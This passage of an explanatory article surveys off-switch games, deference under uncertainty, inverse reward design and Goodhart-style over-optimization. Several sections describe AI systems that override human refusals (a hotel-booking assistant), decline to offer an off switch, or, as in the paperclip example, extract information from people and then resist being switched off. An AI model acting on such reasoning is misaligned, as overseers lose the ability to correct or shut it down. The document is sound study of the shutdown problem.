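E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

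The shop assistant in the earlier example gave a pushy email campaign a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Sending the emails without asking had an expected value of 2. If the assistant can show the owner a draft first, the owner approves it in the good case and vetoes it in the bad case, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The 4 extra points are the expected harm that the veto prevents.

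Asking can also be better than dropping a plan. After the owner cancelled a similar campaign, the assistant estimated about an 18% chance that this one was good and dropped it. If it could ask, it would propose the campaign to the owner instead, because proposing it is worth about 1.8 points and dropping it is worth 0. These figures ignore the owner's time. If each question subtracted 5 points, the assistant in the first example would get only 1 point from asking, and it would send the emails without asking.

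The robot's incentive to defer also depends on treating the off switch as evidence. The robot learns something about its plan when a human presses the switch because the plan is bad, but not when a lightning strike cuts the power. If the shop owner decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 1 on average, and the assistant would do better to act alone, which is worth 2.

### When the human can be wrong

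Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the campaign is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

Sending the emails at once is still worth 2, so asking is better only while e is below 0.4.

The same calculation works at other levels of confidence. If the assistant gives the campaign a probability p, above one half, of being worth +10 and otherwise expects −10, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e), where e is the owner's error rate. Asking is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant defers only if it expects the owner to be wrong less often than it would be itself. At 60% confidence it will consult an owner who is wrong 39% of the time, but at 99% confidence it won't consult one who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

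An AI should not always defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. The paper's formula for the general case amounts to two conditions. Deferring is better than acting directly if the plans the human would reject are bad on average, and better than switching off if the plans the human would approve are good on average.

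*The Off-Switch Game* works out the details for a human who approves a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, this person misjudges a plan worth +10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but misjudges one worth +100 or −100 only about once in 22,000 decisions. This model is generous, because people also make very large mistakes, especially about plans they don't understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this error model and gives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

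If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

σ² · (average responsiveness of approval to U) − |μ| · (probability that the human overrules it).

Responsiveness here means how much the chance of approval rises when the plan becomes slightly more valuable. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would strengthen its incentive to ask, since that incentive grows with σ, but a robot with no idea what people want doesn't know which plans are worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more deferential and less useful, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

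Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved similar results for a robot that learns what a person values from that person's choices. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot must represent its own uncertainty to stay under supervision, rather than settle on a single estimate as standard neural networks do, but representing uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. They also found that some apparent mistakes come from how researchers collect the data. People who compare chatbot answers usually have to pick a winner, even if they find the two answers impossible to compare. They may pick differently the next day, and the robot then underestimates their reliability.

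An AI might not defer even to a perfectly rational human if it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, describes an assistant that is about to run a program to delete some files. The user has version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The program is equally likely to be designed for either version, and only the assistant knows which. On version 1.0, running a program designed for that version is worth +3, but running one designed for version 2.0 crashes the computer and is worth −5.

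If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses. The assistant does better if it runs the older program without asking and asks only about the modern one. A user with version 1.0 then gets the working program when there is one, and knows that if the assistant asks, the program is dangerous to run. Nothing changes for a user with version 2.0, who says yes to every question. This policy raises the average payoff by 0.75, and neither player has made a mistake or wants a different outcome from the other. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

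### Neth's objections

People have often used the theorem about deference to argue that AI can be provably beneficial. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons to doubt this argument. An AI might not value learning about our preferences, and even if it does, it might not trust what it learns.

The case for valuing information rests on a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. It shows that free information never lowers an agent's expected value if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that an advanced AI would meet these conditions. Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, so a real system can only approximate it. A sophisticated agent would also know that it is a physical device whose updating can go wrong. If there is any chance that it will update badly, there is some situation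 in which it should refuse free information.

Designers might also choose to build an AI that does not maximize expected utility, for instance to give more weight to bad outcomes. Such agents sometimes avoid information because they put extra weight on the risk that it will mislead them. Suppose the shop assistant judges every option by its worst possible result. Sending the emails could end at −10, and doing nothing gives 0. Asking could also end at −10 if there is any chance that the owner would approve a bad campaign by mistake. The assistant therefore does nothing and never asks, because the rule meant to make it cautious has removed its reason to consult anyone.

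Neth's other objection concerns misleading signals and uses an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, there is a 90% chance that she says yes to a hotel worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Rob should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The threshold is so low because Alice loses only 5 on average if Rob books a hotel she dislikes, but 45 if he doesn't book one she likes.

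Alice's signal can mislead Rob for many reasons. He might mishear her, or she might be lying, bargaining, or deceiving herself about what she wants. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Neth argues that an AI with such a poor grasp of human psychology would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth's example also shows the difference between deferring to Alice and learning from her. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel even if she said no, so hearing it and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40.

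Once the human can be wrong, whether Rob defers depends on Rob's prior. Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable signal if that prior is reasonable, but a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as a correct reward function. This weakens the appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers who can't write down the correct reward function wouldn't have to, because the robot would defer anyway. Neth borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in such a plan, Rob goes ahead without asking.

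Replies to Neth have been indirect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) cites the paper only in passing, but gives a reason to expect an AI to defer when it matters most. An urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that something terrible will happen otherwise, and an AI that cares about what people want should treat it as such. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog may sometimes disobey its owner, but that doesn't make it a threat to the owner's life.

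A simple calculation partly supports Thorstad. Suppose an assistant thinks a plan has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10. It will defer to someone only if that person is wrong at most 1% of the time. If the bad outcome is −500 instead, it will defer to someone who is wrong up to about 34% of the time. But if it gives that outcome a probability of only one in 10,000, the tolerable error rate drops to about 0.5%. High stakes therefore make an AI much more willing to defer to fallible people only if it already takes the possible disaster seriously, which, as Neth says, depends on its prior.

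In variants of Benavoli and colleagues' game, the human has no incentive to lie, because the robot is trying to help. Mishearing or self-deception can still produce misleading signals, and a person who doubts that the robot is on their side may still have a reason to lie.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants proofs of safety. Strong theorems need strong assumptions about an AI's reasoning, so they may not apply to real systems, and weakening the assumptions to cover real systems leaves little that can be proved. Despite the objections, an uncertain AI will often find it worthwhile to ask. But they do undermine the claim that it always will, which matters a great deal if one unapproved action could be irreversible.

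### Learning without deferring

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. A robot with other sources could disable the switch, use them to learn about U, and then decide whether to go ahead.

Researchers at MIRI developed this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. This seems to give the AI a reason to let people switch it off and take over, since they would at least get the colour right. But the AI is uncertain only about the colour, not about the rest of its objective, which is wrong, so it does better by asking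 people for the colour and then resisting being switched off.

The post also reports an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Russell argues that an AI which starts from a weak prior and gradually learns would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the off-switch paper. He adds that telling an AI how to learn an objective is far easier than writing the objective down, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress towards an AI that ends up with the right goals, but denies that it helps with shutdown. He argues that if the learning procedure leads to a wrong objective, the AI's best course is to extract all the information it can from people and then pursue that objective.

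They disagree mostly about what the AI ends up learning. If it converges on what people really want, little is lost when it stops deferring to them. But if the true objective was never among its hypotheses, it can become certain while it is still wrong.

### Inverse reward design

In the off-switch game, the evidence about the objective is a human's decision about one plan. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the reward function that a designer writes. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective rather than as the definition of success. It considers that evidence good only for the kinds of situation in which the designer tested the reward.

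In the paper's running example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. Rob later comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, so the reward she wrote gives lava a meaningless score. A robot that optimizes this reward literally may drive into the lava.

Rob's model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in testing. Rewards are lists of weights, one for each feature of a path, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Write w̃ for the weights that Alice wrote, w* for the true ones and M̃ for the test environment. The chance that she would write w̃ if the truth were w* is

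P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is a path taken in M̃ by a robot that pursues w̃, and φ(ξ) lists that path's features. The expression in square brackets is the path's true value. The formula therefore makes a written reward likelier if it leads to behaviour in testing that Alice would truly like. The number β measures how skilled Rob takes her to be. At β = 0, her choice carries no information. At β = 2, a reward that earns one more true point in testing is about 7.4 times as likely.

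Rob then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to the probable true ones:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average list of features that the written reward produces in testing, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward Alice could have written. Since the test maps contain no lava, the lava entry in every list is zero, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). Rob learns a lot about dirt and grass from Alice's reward. But if the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, Rob's beliefs about lava don't change, and Rob knows that they haven't.

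Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sampled a limited set of rewards or had the robot act as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was how often the robot entered lava.

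| Version | What the robot observed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A direct label for each terrain, including lava | The written reward put an arbitrary weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Three features from each of two sensors | Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no terrain labels | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gave lava an arbitrary score |
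| Classifier | Guesses of "dirt", "grass" or "target" from the same 50 numbers | The classifier could mistake lava for the target |

In the two versions without terrain labels, Alice intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than robots that maximized the written reward. The results with raw observations followed the same pattern as those with direct labels, which is encouraging because these robots had no category for lava. The classifier version was considerably harder for every method. A classifier with only three labels will probably label at least one lava square a target, and the robot then has to interpret a reward that depends on those labels in a complicated way.

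But the inference alone did not keep the robot out of the lava. An appendix explains that a planner which maximized expected reward would have ignored all the uncertainty that the method had worked out, because of the averaging identity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added a risk-averse planner. It draws a sample of possible rewards from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest value across the sample is highest:

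best path = argmax over ξ of [min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)].

Suppose a path through one lava square is 4 steps shorter than the way around, and each step loses 1 point. The sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10, which average 0. A planner that uses the average goes through the lava to save 4 points. A planner that assumes the worst case counts the lava as −10 and goes around. Both planners have the same beliefs, so they behave differently only because their designers gave them different decision rules.

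The designers also had to choose how to apply that rule and where to set the zero point for rewards. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for a whole path, because a single sampled reward then doesn't have to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. The zero point matters because if one action is defined as worth 0 under every hypothesis, the planner picks it over any alternative that scores below zero in even one sample. In their tests the best zero point was the average behaviour in training, so by default the robot acted much as it had in training. This is close to using a base distribution, except that the pull towards ordinary behaviour weakens as the robot learns more.

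The drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids good surprises as firmly as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if no pot of gold had appeared in training. They expect the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking its designer, Alice, follow-up questions, since it could learn from one answer whether an unfamiliar square is gold or lava.

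## Does correcting a proxy for its expected error prevent over-optimization?

An agent that doubts its proxy score can estimate how far the score is likely to be wrong, correct for that error, and pick the option with the highest corrected score, rather than plan for the worst case. It is still a maximizer. If its model of the errors is right, the correction stops it from expecting too much. Whether the correction also keeps it away from extreme plans depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes.

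### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the shop assistant estimates the extra profit from three promotions, none of which would in fact earn anything. Each estimate is off by a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of $1,000, as likely to be too low as too high. The assistant recommends the promotion with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such errors averages about $850. So the owner expects $850 and gets nothing, although no single estimate was biased. With 30 worthless promotions to choose from, the average disappointment is about $2,000. (The example puts dollar signs on a textbook calculation that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.)

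Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It weakens when one option really is better than the rest. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. If they are two apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original article gave the average disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

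The curse is worse when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the agent tends to choose among the actions it knows least about. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated with errors of about $2, and five that lose $20 each, estimated with errors of about $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest uncorrected estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time, because the larger errors usually push at least one losing action's estimate above all the others.

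### Shrinking the estimates

"Unbiased" can mean that plans truly worth 10 receive an average estimate of 10, or that plans estimated at 10 are truly worth 10 on average. The assistant needs the second, because it knows only the estimates. If the estimates are unbiased only in the first sense and most plans are worth about 0, plans estimated at 10 are worth less than 10 on average, because there are many more mediocre plans to overestimate than excellent ones to underestimate.

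Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior over the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and use Bayes' rule to combine the two. The agent then ranks the options by their posterior means. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean),

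where a variance is a standard deviation squared. The fraction in square brackets lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which the agent then more or less believes, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which it mostly ignores.

Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15. Option A has an estimate of 11 with an error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 120 with an error of 100. The corrected values are

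A: 225 / (225 + 4) × 11 ≈ 10.8

B: 225 / (225 + 10,000) × 120 ≈ 2.6.

An agent that believed the raw estimates would choose B. The corrected agent chooses A.

If the agent wrongly believes that B's error is only 5, it corrects B to 225 / 250 × 120 = 108 and chooses it. B is still worth only 2.6 on average, so the agent loses about 8 points compared with choosing A and overestimates B's value by about 105. The agent chooses B only if it puts B's error below about 48, so it can underestimate the error somewhat and still choose A. But an agent that compares millions of plans will tend to find the ones whose errors it has badly underestimated. This is why the *AISC team report* treats an estimated belief as one more proxy.

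With the right distributions, the correction removes disappointment on average, and the same report gives a short proof. An option's corrected value is its average true value over all the cases in which the agent would see these particular estimates. Because the agent's choice depends only on the estimates, the chosen option is worth exactly its corrected value on average, though a particular choice can still turn out badly.

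Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem when they use one set of results both to pick the winning version and to measure how good it is. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. A company has big advantages over an AI with a proxy for human wishes, because it can calculate the sampling error from the number of users in each test and can use past experiments to estimate how much such changes usually achieve.

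### When the correction leaves the choice alone

If every option has the same prior and the same bell-curve error, the fraction in the formula is the same for all of them. Each score shrinks towards the prior mean in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, gives an example where the quality of an intervention and the noise in its trial both have a standard deviation of 1. A measured performance of 4 suggests a quality of only 2, but the intervention with the highest measured performance is still the best bet.

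In this situation, correction removes the disappointment without making the agent any milder. Suppose the shop assistant scores 1,000 plans, and the plans' true values and its scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 15. The highest score will be about 69 on average. A naive maximizer expects 69 from that plan, and a corrected maximizer expects about 34, but both choose it and get about 34.

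If the errors really follow bell curves of equal width, the assistant should take the top plan. An imposed limit would only do harm here, since a 10% quantilizer would average about 19 from those plans, a little over half as much.

Correction can still affect whether the assistant acts on that plan. A safe plan known to be worth 40 would lose to a raw score of 69 but beat a corrected value of 34. The order can also change if the assistant has different priors for different plans. If everything that looks like fraud starts with a prior mean of −30, a fraudulent-looking plan that scores 40 has a corrected value of 5, and an ordinary plan that scores 20 has a corrected value of 10. But this reversal comes mostly from the designers' opinion of fraud, which they had to put into the prior.

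### Why the tails matter

So correction makes an agent milder only if a higher score sometimes means a lower expected value. This never happens when the errors are normally distributed with the same known variance. Thomas and Kwa (2023) studied when it might happen in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of it. They model stronger optimization as raising a threshold and considering only options that score above it. They later extended this work to the KL limits used in training language models.

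A very high score can come from a high true value, a large error, or some of each. Suppose the true value V and the error X follow identical bell curves and add up to 8 standard deviations. An even split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 8, because a bell curve drops by a larger factor with each further step into its tail. In this case, high scores usually come with high true values.

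Now suppose the true value V and the error X both have heavier tails, with probability density proportional to exp(−√|x|), and their sum is 100. An error of 100 with a true value of 0 is then about 63 times as likely as an even split. Each high score therefore tends to come almost entirely from either value or error. If V and X have the same distribution, the two sources are equally likely, so the agent still gains a lot on average. But if large errors are even moderately more common than large true values, nearly all options that score above a high enough threshold will do so because of error.

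The technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), proves a version of this for each case. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with a bell curve or a bounded error, and the true value has no upper limit, the selected options' average true value grows without limit.

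One reader objected to calling the first outcome "catastrophic", since it leaves people where they started. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the term for a model losing its skill at an old task when it is trained on a new one. They added that the starting point may be terrible too, because a random action by a very capable system could be a disaster.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang looked at what happens on the way to the limit, for several combinations of true value and independent error.

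| True value | Error | Effect of selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | True value keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
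| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the top options |

(A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls off like 1 over some power of x.)

In the paper's example of the last case, the harmful effect appears only around the top one in four million options, so a designer who tested a few thousand plans would have seen the proxy work very well.

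Proxy and true value can become negatively correlated even when the error is independent of the true value, because a power-law error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose an option needs a proxy score of at least 10 to be considered. An option with a true value of 1 then needs an error of at least 9. Under one of the paper's power laws, such errors average 15, for an average score of 16. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average about 16.7, so the options that pass with the lower true value score higher on average.

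### A maximizer that turns down high scores

A score can also contain evidence about how reliable it is. In the example with options A and B, the agent went wrong by being certain that B's error was 5. With that error and its prior, it should almost never see an estimate as high as 120. If it had given even a one-in-a-million chance to an error of 100, it would have concluded from the estimate that the larger error was right.

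To see what this does to an agent's choices, keep the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 15. Suppose that 99% of plans have an error of 5 and 1% have an error of 100, and that the agent can't tell which are which. Applying Bayes' rule to each score gives these values:

| Proxy score | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 34.8 |
| 48 | 38.0 |
| 60 | 20.3 |
| 80 | 1.9 |
| 120 | 2.6 |

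The agent trusts moderate scores almost completely. As scores rise above about 48, it increasingly suspects that the plan is one of the unreliable ones, and by 80 it is nearly certain. If it can choose between a plan that scores 48 and one that scores 120, it chooses the one that scores 48, simply because that plan has the higher expected value.

*The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, an online discussion, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on the same effect, "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability". The effect mainly requires that reliability vary enough from one option to another.

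The AI Safety Camp team made a similar calculation in 2023 with a continuous range of error sizes. In one example, each action's error followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was drawn from an exponential distribution. The average true value at each proxy score, which a corrected maximizer uses to rank actions, peaked at moderate scores and fell back towards the prior mean at higher ones. The result was much the same whether the true values followed a bell curve or were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

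This is a very pure case of derived caution. The agent can't ask anyone a question, and nobody has given it a base distribution, a cap or a worst-case rule. It avoids extreme scores because it knows that the proxy is sometimes badly wrong and that these errors usually show up at extreme scores.

The team also varied the tails directly, using a family of distributions with tails ranging from lighter than a bell curve's to very heavy. The corrected value failed to rise indefinitely only when the error's tail was at least as heavy as an exponential curve's and heavier than the true value's. *AISC team report* notes that this seems to agree with the theorem Thomas and Kwa proved.

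Another of the team's examples, "Goodhart's rollercoaster", shows that a moderate score can be more misleading than an extreme one. The errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and the true values lay between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 most likely reflects a true value of about 0.4 with hardly any error. A score of 0.6 is above the range of true values, so it most likely reflects a true value of about −0.4 with an error of about 1. At a score of 1.4, the likely true value is back to about 0.4. An agent that corrects for expected error can follow these ups and downs. A rule that only blocked unusually high scores would allow the option that scored 0.6 and might block the better option that scored 1.4.

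But the agent's caution depends on which errors its model includes. In the table above, the corrected value starts to rise again above a score of about 80, because the agent has no hypothesis in which errors are typically larger than 100. At a score of about 1,730, it would exceed its earlier peak. Under the agent's model, such a score is all but impossible, since it would require an error of about 17 standard deviations. If a plan did score that high, the cause would almost certainly be something the model left out, yet the agent would choose the plan.

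### If the error depends on the true value

The results about tails assume that the error in an option's score is independent of its true value. Under that assumption, choosing options that score above a threshold is never worse on average than choosing at random. For any given error, an option passes the threshold only if its true value is high enough, and removing the less valuable options never lowers the average of those that remain. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also shows that, without independence, optimizing can be worse than choosing at random even when the evaluator's errors average zero at every level of true value.

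It is hard to believe that the error is independent of the true value for the proxies that people worry about most. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiles, which are normally a good sign that people are happy, but not in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than real people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative too, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both cases the proxy fails because the option is of a different kind from the usual ones, so the error and the true value change together. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence is a strong assumption. They think this sort of failure is more important overall, but they didn't set out to model it.

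If the error isn't independent of the true value, a proxy can mislead even when tails are light and errors are small. Another comment on the post starts with a true value and an error that both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. If they are independent, harder selection keeps raising the true value. The comment then removes the error from every option whose true value is more than 1 standard deviation from the average. This makes the proxy more accurate, but errors can no longer raise the scores of excellent options, so mediocre options with large errors take all the top places. The comment puts the limiting true value at 0, while a direct calculation gives 1. In both cases, harder selection no longer raises the true value without limit.

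The correction itself doesn't require independence. The proof that it removes disappointment works for any relationship between value and error, provided the agent has that relationship right. If it doesn't, the correction can point in the wrong direction. Suppose both follow bell curves with mean 0, the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance (a measure of how they move together) is −1.5, so worse plans tend to have more inflated scores. The standard formula for the average true value at a score u is

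(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) × u = −0.25u.

An agent that assumes independence calculates 1 / (1 + 4) × u = 0.2u instead. It estimates that a plan scoring 10 is worth 2, when such plans are worth −2.5 on average, so it picks the plan with the highest score when it should pick the one with the lowest. This does not contradict the more reassuring result of Majka and El-Mhamdi, which requires the true value to vary more than the error.

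El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which selecting for the proxy drives the true value towards minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so the problem doesn't show up in the usual summary statistics. The true value falls because the error has a heavier tail for worse options.

They also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose user gradually acquires a taste for whatever it shows. The proxy and the true objective both measured the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The only difference was that the proxy underestimated how strongly past content would shape the user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. Shrinking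 all the proxy scores by the same fraction would have left the same version ranked first.

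## When does averaging over possible objectives still favour extreme plans?

An agent with several candidate objectives can average them and maximize the result. If it can learn nothing more before it acts, it behaves as though the average were its known objective. Uncertainty then restrains it only if the average favours moderate plans. Whether it does depends mostly on how quickly each objective's value levels off as more resources go to that objective, and on whether any plan serves several objectives at once.

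### Dividing a budget

Suppose the shop assistant has 100 hours to divide between winning new customers (goal A) and looking after regulars (goal B). It is 60% sure that the owner really wants A and 40% sure that the owner really wants B. If every hour is worth as much as the last, spending x hours on A and the rest on B has an average value of

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x.

This grows with x, so the assistant puts all 100 hours into A. It would do the same at 51% confidence in A, but at 49% it would put all 100 hours into B.

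Suppose value grows with the square root of the hours, so the first few hours do much more good than the last few. The assistant then maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x). The best split is proportional to the squares of the probabilities, 0.36 to 0.16, which gives about 69 hours to A and 31 to B. A rule that maximizes the value achieved on the worse-served goal would give each goal 50 hours, even if the assistant were 99% sure of A.

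Another rule raises each of the two values to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, which gives 60 hours to A and 40 to B. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) place the sum at 0 on a scale of aversion to inequality, the product at 1 and the minimum at infinity. Square-root value is at one half. When they asked people to choose the best compromise between three groups, most people preferred the product's answer to the sum's. But all three groups exist, whereas only one of the assistant's possible goals is the true one.

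| Hours for A and B | Average if value is linear | Average if value is a square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60 | 6.00 |
| 69 and 31 | 53.8 | 7.21 |
| 60 and 40 | 52 | 7.18 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 7.07 |

With an equal split, the assistant loses a sixth of the achievable value in the linear case but only 2% in the square-root case. Diminishing returns have to be fairly strong to make the best plan much less extreme, though. If value grows as x to the power 0.9, the assistant still gives A about 98 of the 100 hours.

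### Armstrong's 1,005 variables

Stuart Armstrong argues for expected-value maximization on the grounds that designers often know more about what people want than they put into the objective. His 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an agent a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Each variable's value is the square root of what the agent spends on it.

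Some of the 1,000 uncertain variables are "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. The post gives the difference as a factor of 40, but the behaviour it reports fits a factor of 1,600 (40 squared), so the calculations here use 1,600.

| What the agent maximizes | Each known variable | Each ordinary uncertain variable | Each stiff variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
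| Average of all 105 that matter (40 stiff) | 8.3 | 0.8 | almost 0 |
| Lowest of the 105 that matter (1 stiff) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Lowest of the 105 that matter (40 stiff) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first agent ignores every variable it isn't sure about, which is the usual Goodhart failure. The second knows that each uncertain variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and spends about two thirds of its budget on these variables. It still neglects the stiff ones, some of which people probably care about.

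Armstrong's third objective adds the belief that human value is fragile, so that losing any one important thing ruins the whole. With one stiff variable, the agent mostly gambles that people don't care about it. With 40, the chance that people care about at least one of them is almost 99%, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level. This plan is not extreme, even though the agent is still maximizing an expected value.

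The plan in the last row puts more than 98% of the budget into the 40 stiff variables, although only about four of them matter. If people cared about the average, this plan would be worth about a tenth as much as the second agent's. The minimum is therefore a good objective only if value is that fragile. Armstrong later argued, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, that any good reason for using a minimum can be built into the average instead.

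### Errors that cancel out

In that model, people either want more of a variable or don't care about it. Armstrong acknowledges a harder case, in which the agent suspects that a variable matters but doesn't know whether people want it high or low. If both are equally likely, they cancel in the average and the agent acts as though the variable didn't matter.

*All I know is Goodhart*, a 2019 post in the same series, applies this to the whole gap between a proxy and the true objective. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the average is just the proxy, and the agent maximizes it as if it were the true objective. But people who worry about Goodhart's law don't think the errors are symmetrical. In the post's example, a nail factory uses the number of straight pieces of metal as a proxy for the number of nails. The opposite error would make the true objective twice the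 number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants.

So Armstrong adds to the agent's beliefs the fact that maximizing the proxy turns out worse than some default plan. Suppose the default is worth 10, and the plan with the highest proxy score gets 100, but its true value is equally likely to be 150 above or 150 below that score. On average that plan is worth 100. The new fact rules out the higher value, so the plan must be worth −50, and the agent chooses the default.

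One reader replied that the agent would find a different plan. If another extreme plan scores 99 and has an unrelated error, the new fact doesn't affect that plan, and the agent picks it. To prevent this, the designers would have to know how errors in different extreme plans are related, which is much more than knowing that Goodhart's law exists.

### The robot that is 50.1% sure

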